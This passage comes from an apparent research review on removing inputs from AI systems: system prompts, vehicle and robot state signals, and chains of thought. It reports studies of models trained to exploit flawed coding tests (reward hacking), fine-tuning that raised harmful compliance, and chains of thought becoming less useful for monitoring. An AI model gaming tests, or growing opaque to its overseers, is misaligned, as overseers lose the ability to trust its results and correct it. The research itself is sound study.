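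Predicting before fine-tuning whether a behaviour will stay with its prompt would be more useful still. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours (such as mentioning goblins in every answer) and 15 system prompts. For each model, they subtracted the average rate of the behaviour under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference means the behaviour stayed with the training prompt.

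This difference tended to be larger when the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from its usual one, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" usually showed the behaviour under other prompts too. Qwen3-4B trained with that prompt exploited flawed coding tests 69.0% of the time under the same prompt and 69.5% of the time under others.

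Zhao and colleagues also reduced the distance directly by training a model to respond to web text under a playful persona as it would with no persona. They then taught the model reward hacking under that persona. Without the first step, hacking was 18.5 percentage points more common under the persona than under other prompts, but the first step eliminated this difference. The same prompt can therefore confine a behaviour in one model and let it spread in another with a different training history, so developers should repeat their tests after each stage of training.

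Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% during training like that used for its products. In Zhao and colleagues' coding experiment, a training prompt that encouraged cheating lowered the rate of cheating from 41.8% to 23.3% under the default prompt, but only from 54.7% to 45.1% under a helpful-assistant prompt. Results varied widely between runs. These experiments measured different behaviours in very different models, so neither shows how well the method works in general.

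Behaviour rewarded under one system prompt can spread beyond it. OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT using a scoring system that often favoured answers mentioning goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied these rewards only under the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread to other parts of its models, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March 2026, yet mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never launched with it. OpenAI then added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. A test of GPT-5.5 with this instruction would understate how strongly training had instilled the habit.

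### Safety prompts and fine-tuning

Researchers had already found in 2024 that a mismatch between training and test prompts can protect a model. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied a known problem, which is that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless material can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on school mathematics problems with and without a standard safety prompt, then tested each version both ways. The last column shows the percentage of 400 harmful requests that drew a fully harmful answer:

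| Fine-tuning | Test | Mathematics accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No safety prompt | 20.3% | 2.8% |
| None | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| No safety prompt | No safety prompt | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Safety prompt | No safety prompt | 31.6% | 6.8% |
| No safety prompt | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning gave the worst result. Fine-tuning on mathematics seems to have taught the model to comply with requests, and this tendency was strongest in the context where the model had learned it. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards, which lowered mathematics accuracy by about three points.

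For the model trained with the safety prompt, removing the prompt reduced harmful answers from 18.1% to 6.8%. A team that tested the model without the prompt, assuming that was the worst case, would have underestimated the risk. Lyu and colleagues' results are a strong reason to test a model both with the exact prompt that users will have and without it.

In other systems, the prompt hides problems that appear without it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a search for unintended habits that models pick up from patterns in their training data. The researchers found far fewer of these habits, but still found some, when they included Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models. Tests with those prompts show how the model behaves in Anthropic's own applications, but outside developers can use the same model without them.

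### What a system prompt changes inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, looked for the effects of system prompts in the internal states of 17 models. They asked each model 100 questions, both without a system prompt and with each of 20 prompts. At every layer, they measured how similar the tokens' internal states were to one another, then compared that pattern with and without the prompt. A score of 1 meant the patterns were identical, and they counted a layer as changed if it scored below 0.95.

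Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50.3% of the layers on average, and formatting instructions changed 44.5%. Safety instructions changed only 7.3%, about the same as minimal prompts (4.9%). Yet a simple classifier could identify the prompt's category from any layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions but that these instructions do not deeply affect their processing, and that this helps explain why users can so often get around them.

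The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Its questions covered general knowledge, reasoning and creative writing, where an instruction to refuse dangerous requests should change the answers very little. Earlier research cited by Usama and Chang also suggests that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal state, so a small change in that state could have a large effect on behaviour.

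Similar doubts apply to Usama and Chang's comparison of safety prompts with the prompt "You have no restrictions." Both changed the same layers by almost the same amounts, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang infer that both engage nearly identical computations. But they measured the size of each change and not its direction, so prompts that pushed the model in opposite directions could produce the same measurements.

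They also tested whether the changed layers affect behaviour by replacing the states in the five most altered layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than replacing the states in the five least altered layers. However, the test used ten coding questions and measured how much of each answer looked like code, so it supports the findings about format but does not show what safety prompts do when a request is dangerous. Testing that requires removing the safety prompt and giving the model harmful requests.

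### What a system prompt changes in refusals

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, did measure responses to such requests, in 13 models. A prompt can increase refusals of dangerous requests in two ways. It can make the model better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones, or it can make the model readier to refuse everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements, separates the two. If H is the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

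d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate dangerous requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and varied how precisely each prompt said what to do. The choice of priority explained 28.6% of the variation in c (response bias) that other factors left unexplained, and 8.0% of the equivalent variation in d′ (sensitivity). More precise prompts made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve d′.

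The average c was 0.553 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.302 with prompts that encouraged refusal. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the average, the formulas imply that this change would raise refusals of dangerous requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4.0% to 6.7%. An evaluation with only dangerous requests would show an eight-point improvement, even though the model would be no better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

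The results are less certain for the most advanced models. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each received only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the other models. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, classified most of the responses. In a check of 105 responses from the three advanced models, a human rater agreed with 68.6% of the final labels. Most disagreements were over answers that offered a safe alternative, which the main analysis counts as non-refusals.

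The main statistical analysis compared system prompts with one another and left out the condition with no prompt, so it is better evidence about rewording a prompt than about removing one. The same measurements would work for both, as long as the test includes safe requests. If removing a prompt lowers H and F together and leaves d′ unchanged, the model has become less cautious but can still tell harmful requests from safe ones, and a short instruction may be enough to restore its caution. If d′ also falls, the model has become worse at telling them apart, and an instruction that only makes it more likely to refuse would not fix that.

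## Vehicle and robot state signals

Driving and robot models usually receive camera images and readings of the machine's own state, such as its speed or the positions of its joints. Some also receive a short history of earlier images, which shows how the machine has been moving. These signals can predict a human demonstrator's next action better than the current image, because people rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. They are also easier to learn from than images, and this can slow learning from the images, as it did in the robot arms described earlier.

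Suppose a recording captures a driver's action ten times a second for 20 seconds. The driver accelerates for 15 seconds, then sees a pedestrian and brakes for the last five. A model that copies the previous action gets 198 of the 199 actions after the first right, or 99.5%. Its only error is at the moment the driver starts braking. This error has no consequences in the recording, because the next input includes the human driver's braking, which the model then copies. On the road, the previous action is the model's own, so if it was accelerating, it keeps accelerating and never brakes.

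A model that uses only the current image and is right 97% of the time would score lower on the recording. But if its errors were independent, it would miss the pedestrian three times in a row only once in about 37,000 cases. Real errors cluster, since a model that gets one image wrong will probably get the next one wrong a tenth of a second later, but this model can still recover.

### The copycat problem

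Wen, Lin and colleagues called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Behavioral cloning trains a model to predict an expert's recorded actions. Researchers had noticed that models given several past observations sometimes performed worse than models given only the latest one, even though they predicted held-out expert actions better. Overfitting could not explain this, because it would have made the held-out predictions worse. Wen and colleagues proposed that the problem arises when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the model can infer the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive images are often enough to infer it.

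They tested the idea on six simulated robots. For each task, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, once for the expert and once for its imitator, the model that had learned from it. The imitator was more predictable than the expert in every task. For a humanoid robot, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the imitator. Imitators that were much more predictable than their experts also tended to earn lower rewards, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

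In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found the same copying in a driving simulator. In their 100 hours of training data, 68.8% of actions were almost identical to the one before. They replaced the model's image history with copies of the current image, so that a moving car appeared to be standing still. The model then stopped in 40.9% of the cases where it had previously driven on, although nothing in the scene required it to. To reduce the copying, they trained the part of the network that processes history to predict only the change in action, which cannot be done by repeating the previous action. This reduced the unnecessary stops to 16.2%.

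### Planning a route without a camera

A similar shortcut cast doubt on a standard driving test. The test uses nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measures how far a model's planned path over the next three seconds lies from the path the human driver took. A small network called AD-MLP, which used only the car's state and past path, had already matched leading planners. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the past path from the inputs because a human driver had produced it. Their network, Ego-MLP, received the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command such as "turn left".

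| Planner | Inputs | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | State only | 0.35 m |
| VAD | Cameras and state | 0.37 m |
| UniAD | Cameras and state | 0.46 m |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | State only | 0.83 m |
| UniAD | Cameras only | 1.03 m |
| VAD | Cameras only | 1.25 m |

When Li and colleagues gave the driving model VAD blank images, its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m, but it rose to 6.16 m when they set the model's speed reading to zero. Part of the reason is that 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead.

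That last figure overstates how much VAD needs its speed input. Zero is a valid speed, and VAD planned a nearly stationary path, which would be right for a parked car. A version trained without the state in its planning module had an error of 0.72 m, so the state reduced the error by about 0.35 m. Most of the increase to 6.16 m came from planning with a false reading.

Camera input mattered more on other measures, such as how often a planned path hit the edge of the road. With blank images, VAD's rate rose from 2.47% to 3.71%. Ego-MLP's rate was 2.93%, compared with 1.59% for UniAD. But this measure can also be misleading. When VAD's speed reading was zero, its rate fell to 1.23%, because a car that hardly moves seldom leaves the road.

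Averaging across the whole test also hid how much the cameras helped on turns. Training a simple camera-based planner to recognise map features cut its collision rate from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but raised it from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only about 13% of the test, so the overall collision rate rose.

### How driving tests have changed

Newer tests are designed to make this shortcut less useful. According to *Driving on Memory* (2026), the NAVSIM benchmark leaves out scenes that a car could handle almost perfectly by keeping its speed constant. It also scores planners on rule compliance, progress and comfort in a short simulation, instead of on distance from the human driver's path. On NAVSIM, a network using only the car's state was no longer competitive with planners that used sensors.

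However, the other vehicles in NAVSIM do not react to the car. In a *closed-loop* test, each action changes what the model receives next. Bench2Drive runs 44 interactive scenarios of this kind in a simulator. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes HUGSIM as a closed-loop test that uses photorealistic reconstructions of real drives. A recording tests a model only in situations the human driver reached. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in closed loop, a small deviation can lead to a situation missing from the data, where the model may do even worse. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites tests in which planners that did well on recordings collided in interactive scenarios.

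Researchers still often test a planner's reliance on vehicle state by setting its speed input to zero. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), this raised the VAD planner's error by more than 800%. A planner that processed the scene and the vehicle state separately had steadier scores when its speed reading was disturbed, including on the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive benchmarks.

Simulated scores can also be flawed. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) reports that a planner with no view of the road could rank highest on NAVSIM, even though its paths matched the recorded ones poorly. The high rank came from scoring rules that did not penalize a failure when the reference drive failed too, not from reliance on speed.

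Recordings can also be informative if they contain varied enough driving. On the more diverse scenes of *DriveE2E* (2025), AD-MLP had the largest path error of the planners tested and also drove worst in closed loop. Much of the nuScenes result was therefore due to easy roads.

### Robots that carry on without the object

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a robotic version of the problem in *ReViP*. In what they call false completion, a robot behaves as if it has finished a task when the camera shows that it has not. They had π0, a vision-language-action policy that receives joint readings as well as images and an instruction, pick up a cup and put it somewhere else. They made the gripper close too early, so the joint readings suggested a successful grasp while the cup was still visibly outside the gripper.

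In 46 of 50 trials where the state readings conflicted with the camera, the robot carried on to the destination without the cup. With the readings set to zero, it did so in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33. But zeroing the readings also lowered its success rate on the ordinary task from 70% to 40%, so the readings were useful when they didn't conflict with the camera.

The researchers then built eight simulated tasks in which the robot drops an object, a similar object takes the target's place, or the target and its destination move. π0 succeeded 36% of the time. Their system adds a second model that describes the scene in words, such as "the cheese is not in the gripper", and uses the description to adjust the policy's visual features. This system succeeded 59% of the time, or 62% with a larger second model. Some of that improvement may come simply from having another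 capable vision model. The success rates also do not separate robots that ignored a dropped object from robots that tried and failed to pick it up.

### When recordings hide the need for state

In driving, the recordings made the state look almost sufficient. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, found a robot policy for which recordings made it look unnecessary. They removed one input at a time from a policy that generates each sequence of movements in a single step, and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The figures are success rates over 500 trials for each group of tasks:

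| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
| State | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| Image (wrist camera kept) | 82.2% | 96.0% | 85.4% | 31.8% |
| Instruction | 82.0% | 97.2% | 8.8% | 55.2% |

On recorded demonstrations, the policy without state was about as accurate as the complete one, with errors 0.93 to 1.03 times as large. LIBERO's scenes are fixed, so the images largely reveal where the arm is. But when the policy controlled the robot, removing the state hurt performance more than removing any other input in three of the four groups.

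Nearly all the positions from which the policy without state failed were recoverable. Chen and colleagues tested this by saving the simulation just before the grasp in failed attempts and restarting both policies from there. The complete policy succeeded in 94.4% of these restarts and the policy without state in 5.6%. When both started from positions that the complete policy had reached in successful attempts, their success rates were 100% and 38.9%. Each figure comes from only 36 trials, but the gaps are very large.

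Chen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the state adds little new information but presents the situation in a form that is easier to learn from and still works away from the demonstrated path. This explanation implies that they trained the second policy without the state. If so, the average drop of 70 points shows how much having the state helps, but not whether training with it created a baseline shortfall.

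### Failed cameras and false readings

State readings can also serve as a backup when a camera fails. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T, in versions with and without state. With working cameras, the two versions of π0.5 succeeded on 95.3% and 94.7% of the Spatial tasks, so an ordinary test would show almost no benefit from state. When the wrist camera was black from the start, the success rate was 21.3% with state and 0% without it. On a real robot with the other camera black, the scores were 9 out of 10 with state and 0 out of 10 without it. These comparisons rest on one training run per version.

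The state gave much less protection when a camera froze and kept sending an old image. With a frozen wrist camera, both versions of π0.5 almost always failed, and the version with state moved another object by more than 2 cm in 42.7% of attempts, compared with 37.3% for the version without it. With a black wrist image, the version with state did so in only 5.3% of attempts. A frozen image was therefore more dangerous than a black one, which the low success rates alone would not have shown. Training with blacked-out images helped in most conditions but increased unintended contact in some.

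*DERAIL* (2026) compares false or uninformative inputs across five robot policies. Its experimenters replaced every image with a uniform colour, replaced the instruction with "remain still", or froze the state at its first reading. Each altered score is an average over 2,000 LIBERO trials, while the unaltered scores come from earlier reports:

| Policy | Unaltered | Uniform image | "Remain still" | Frozen state |
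|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.0% | 60.3% | 41.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 1.7% | 19.3% | 7.9% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 1.9% | 55.6% | no state input |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 86.6% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 0.1% | 58.7% | no state input |

π0's 7.9% is hard to square with *ReViP*, where Li and colleagues zeroed its state on the same four groups of tasks and success fell only from 94.2% to 90.5%. A frozen reading may do more harm because it looks valid and keeps placing the arm at its starting point. A policy fine-tuned with zeros in place of the state would also cope well with zeros, so the two tests may differ in training as well as in the replacement value. Neither figure on its own shows how much π0 depends on its state.

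The "remain still" results show that policies often infer the task from the scene. In the Goal group, where the same scene allows ten different tasks, they completed the original task in at most 12.8% of trials. Images can also lead a robot to continue what it was doing. In the training data, a gripper close to an object nearly always goes on to grasp it, and even a policy fine-tuned to obey "remain still" often continued the grasp when that instruction arrived midway. Removing the state input would not prevent this, because the image also shows what the robot was about to do.

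### When removal is not a fair test

A single image does not show how fast a car is moving, so a planner with no other information has to guess. Chuang and colleagues withheld the speed reading from all their driving models. In regular traffic, the model with only the current image completed 37.6 of 100 drives on average. The model with an image history completed 67.1 despite its tendency to copy, so removing the history to eliminate the copying would have made the driving much worse. With the remedy described above, the model with the history completed 78.1.

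A large drop in performance after removing speed or joint readings is weak evidence of a harmful dependence, since any controller might need them. A more informative test keeps the readings accurate and changes the scene so that continuing the current movement is wrong, for example by putting a pedestrian in the road or making the robot drop what it is carrying. A model that uses these readings properly should still brake for the pedestrian or go back for the object.

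## When a model needs its chain of thought

Unless a chain of thought contains tool results, the model wrote it using only the question and its own weights. Removing it therefore takes away work already done rather than outside information, whereas removing a speed reading from a planner takes away information the planner may have no other way to get. A model may depend on its chain of thought for two reasons. The task may need more successive steps than one pass through the network allows, in which case any model of the same design would have to write out intermediate steps. Or the task may be one the model could have learned to answer directly, but it always wrote first in training and came to rely on doing so.

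Comparing the model with one trained to answer directly helps to separate these reasons. If the task requires written reasoning, the comparison model also fails, so the gain is large and the baseline shortfall is close to zero. If the comparison model succeeds, most of the loss is shortfall. Lin and colleagues' driving model, for example, did no better than a version trained without written reasoning.

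### Why one pass has limited depth

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes each token in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, the state at one position can draw on earlier positions, but only on what the layer below has computed. With 60 layers, only about 60 steps can build on one another. A longer prompt lets the network do more work in parallel but adds no layers. When the model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer, and the next pass can build on it through all 60 layers again.

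Suppose five cups in a row hold the letters A to E. One move takes the third cup to the front, and another takes the last cup to third place. Doing them in that order gives C A E B D, while the opposite order gives E A B C D. Since order matters, a model can't find the final arrangement just by counting how often each move occurs. It can instead write down the arrangement after every move, so that working out each line requires only the previous line and the next move.

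A network that cannot write out intermediate steps could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes seven rounds for 128 moves and one more each time the list doubles in length. The number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can perform.

### A ceiling on accuracy without the chain

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turned this argument into a limit on accuracy. They showed that one pass is equivalent to a *shallow circuit*, a network of simple logic gates whose depth stays constant as the input grows. (Some of the gates take a majority vote, which allows the circuit to count.) The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy that any such circuit can reach:

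ceiling = highest value of P(circuit's answer is correct), over all circuits of depth at most d and size at most nˢ

Here n is the length of the input, and d and s are constants chosen in advance. Without these limits, a huge circuit could store the answer to every input of a given length.

An *erasing intervention* lets the model finish its chain and then replaces it with something that doesn't depend on what the chain said, such as filler, random tokens or the question repeated. The necessity theorem states that, for any transformer and any training method:

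accuracy with the chain erased ≤ ceiling

accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the chain − ceiling

In the proof, replacing the chain means that the passes that produced it have no effect on the answer. The answer then depends only on the simple procedure that writes the replacement and the one pass that reads it. Both are shallow circuits, and joining two shallow circuits gives another shallow circuit, which by definition cannot exceed the ceiling.

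The cup moves belong to the group A₅, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The task is to find the product of n random elements, which is the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying them all in order. A random guess is right one time in 60. For long lists, the ceiling on accuracy is practically the same, at most 1/60 + 1/nᵏ for any constant k.

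To see why, suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. To use it on a particular list g₁, …, gₙ with product y, one could choose random elements h₀, …, hₙ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new list is random, but each h inside it cancels with its inverse, so its product is h₀⁻¹yhₙ. Undoing h₀ and hₙ turns the circuit's answer into a guess at y. A shallow circuit could make many such guesses in parallel, and their overall pattern would reveal y. It could therefore solve every list, which contradicts the standard but unproved conjecture in complexity theory that NC¹ is not contained in TC⁰. The A₅ ceiling depends on this conjecture, but the necessity theorem does not.

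### Need and reliance in small models

He and colleagues trained small transformers on four groups. Some learned to write the running product after each element. Others learned to answer in one pass, with the correct running product as a training target at every position. The figures are approximate percentages for networks with four layers and lists of 128 elements:

| Group | Ceiling | With chain | Chain erased | Trained to answer directly | Gain | Baseline shortfall |
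|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 98.3 | 0 |
| S₅ (all 120 rearrangements of five objects) | 1.7 | 100 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 98.3 | 0.8 |
| A₄ × Z₅ (a mixed group of 60 elements) | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 25 | 75 | 23.3 |
| Z₆₀ (addition modulo 60) | 100 | 100 | 1.7 | 100 | 0 | 98.3 |

Every model can only guess when its chain is erased, but the reasons differ by task. The A₅ task requires the chain. On Z₆₀, a network can answer by counting, so the entire drop in accuracy comes from how the model learned. The result is similar for parity, which asks whether a string has an odd number of ones. Models that wrote a chain fell from 100% to about 50% without it, while 15 of 18 models trained to answer directly solved the task. On A₄ × Z₅, a shallow solution exists, but the models learned only part of it.

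The shortfall also depends on how researchers train the comparison model. Direct models trained only on the final answer learned nothing about any of the four groups, even for lists of eight elements. Compared with those models, the Z₆₀ model would have no shortfall, and its chain of thought would look indispensable.

The ceiling applies to long inputs, and a real network can exceed it on short ones. On A₅, direct models tracked the product for about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. A chain helped only if it recorded every running product. Models that recorded every second product scored no better than chance. A four-layer network has ample depth to multiply two elements, so this failure must come from training rather than from the limit on depth.

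### Erasing and shuffling the chains of reasoning models

The same researchers tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME. They let each model finish its chain of thought, edited the chain, and then made the model answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, the only model they tested on AIME, lost 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 on the 2025 problems. Models trained further by reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, even when the reward was random.

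Nobody knows the ceilings of these benchmarks. By the theorem, the loss must be at least the accuracy with the chain minus the ceiling, so the measured losses are upper limits on how much the tasks themselves require writing, and the true requirement could be much smaller. When He and colleagues put the group problems into words, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-step A₅ problems with its chain and 1% with filler. On Z₆₀, where one pass could in principle suffice, its accuracy fell from 60% to 1%. They had expected almost no loss there.

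Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, whereas shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain. The order of the reasoning may still matter, because the experimenters shuffled the sentences after the model had already done the work in order. The model then only had to find the sentence that stated the answer, and shuffling the tokens breaks up that sentence. The correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the token-shuffled chains, but the models could rarely pick it out.

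We can learn little about a chain of thought from how much accuracy drops when its tokens are shuffled. Two transformers constructed by He and colleagues write identical chains and always answer correctly. When the tokens are shuffled, one still answers perfectly and the other falls to chance, because they process the altered chain differently.

### Opaque serial depth

The ceiling is a property of a task. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a corresponding measure for networks. This measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest calculation a system can perform between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, every token is such a point, so the measure covers a single pass.

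The Google DeepMind researchers measure a network's depth by breaking it into operations on at most two numbers. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree on what a layer is. Adding four numbers, for instance, takes two rounds of pairwise addition. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is probably impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T for T tokens, or 11,662 at its maximum context length.

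Other designs can go much deeper. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model reasons in hidden vectors instead of words, its total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of hidden steps.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text and revises it repeatedly, passing both tokens and numerical vectors between revisions. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that DiffusionGemma's bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the vectors count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. Reducing the vectors to a few likely tokens did not lower benchmark scores, which supports the smaller figure.

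Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, set out more specific rules. These researchers, most of them at Redwood Research, count text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human-readable material. Developers must not have added other kinds of output, such as vectors, or modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, a hidden state of d numbers and S tokens of context, the depth is roughly:

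L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the context adds only 60 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. A thousand steps of hidden reasoning would raise it to about 5.2 million. Among open-weight models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

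Both measures give an upper bound on how much a model could work out between readable tokens. They don't measure how much it does work out, or which tasks it can solve that way. Sheffield and colleagues' measure also counts a chain of thought as readable even if it becomes garbled in training and people can't understand it. The researchers chose this deliberately, and it makes it possible to calculate the depth before training starts.

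Differences in depth may already matter in practice. The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist said the model's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, though it is unclear what made the chain of thought less useful. In He and colleagues' experiments, doubling the layers from four to eight more than tripled the number of elements a model could track without writing.

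### Written steps that make no difference

Even when a model needs a chain of thought, it may not need all of it. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that cutting chains short and inserting errors could lower accuracy, which suggested that models used at least part of what they wrote. But *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that such tests can largely measure where the answer appears. Worked solutions to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Introducing errors into the last third of these solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, accuracy fell by only 4 points in the same test.

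Garcia also gave models correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for one with 32 billion. Garcia recommends that experimenters test models on the question alone, record where the chain states the answer, and corrupt each part of the chain in turn.

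Later steps often contribute little even without this problem. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimated the probability of the final answer after each step of a reasoning model's chain. The probability often jumped to a high, stable value in a single step, well before the chain ended. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found a similar point nearer the end of much shorter chains, at the fifth of six steps on GSM8K. Long chains probably contain more checking and repetition after the model has found the answer.

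Researchers can also remove steps from the middle of a chain of thought. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reduces a chain to a core sequence of steps and compares those steps with the ones that were easiest to remove. It treats importance as a matter of degree, with many steps between these extremes. As with overlapping documents, two steps that state the same result may each look unnecessary when removed alone, even though the model needs one of them.

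A model that can keep writing after an error often recovers from it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered chains from nine open models on problems that all of them had solved. For example, they inserted random characters, unrelated Wikipedia text or false mathematical facts, then let the model continue. Most models nearly always recovered, though early changes did more harm and some chains became more than three times as long. Paraphrasing the chain lowered accuracy even though it preserved the meaning. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which seem to help models notice errors.

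### Performance with reasoning switched off

Replacing a model's chain of thought with filler tokens tests whether the model needs the chain's content or only the extra computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler could replace a chain on certain tasks, but noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from it on common benchmarks. Greenblatt (2025) found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that newer models can benefit. Shown ten examples and asked to answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% with no filler and 51.0% with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. It solved 90.6% when it could reason in writing.

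Filler therefore provided about an eighth of the benefit of written reasoning. This fits the depth argument, because filler gives each layer more positions to work with but adds no sequential passes. Models can still use the extra positions for computation. *Reading Between the Dots* decoded intermediate results from the hidden states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 at these positions with 80% to 95% accuracy. Filler can also confuse a model. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while repeating the problem ten times raised the score from the same baseline to 68.3%.

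Newer models can do more in one pass, so the need for a chain of thought on problems of a fixed size can disappear as models improve. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, one of 13 models tested, multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without written reasoning or filler.

Memorized answers can also make a chain of thought look unnecessary. Greenblatt avoided older competition problems, including the collection that MATH-500 comes from, because Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of them immediately and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones. On the new set, its success rate fell as problems became harder. It solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong student three to four minutes.

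The type of task matters at least as much. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that written reasoning raised the average score of three models by about 60 points on GSM8K and MATH, but by only 3.2 on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, and 1.4 on ARC, a set of science questions. The average gain on a programming test was 1.2 points, but one model lost 28.7 points and another gained 23.2.

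### Why the results differ

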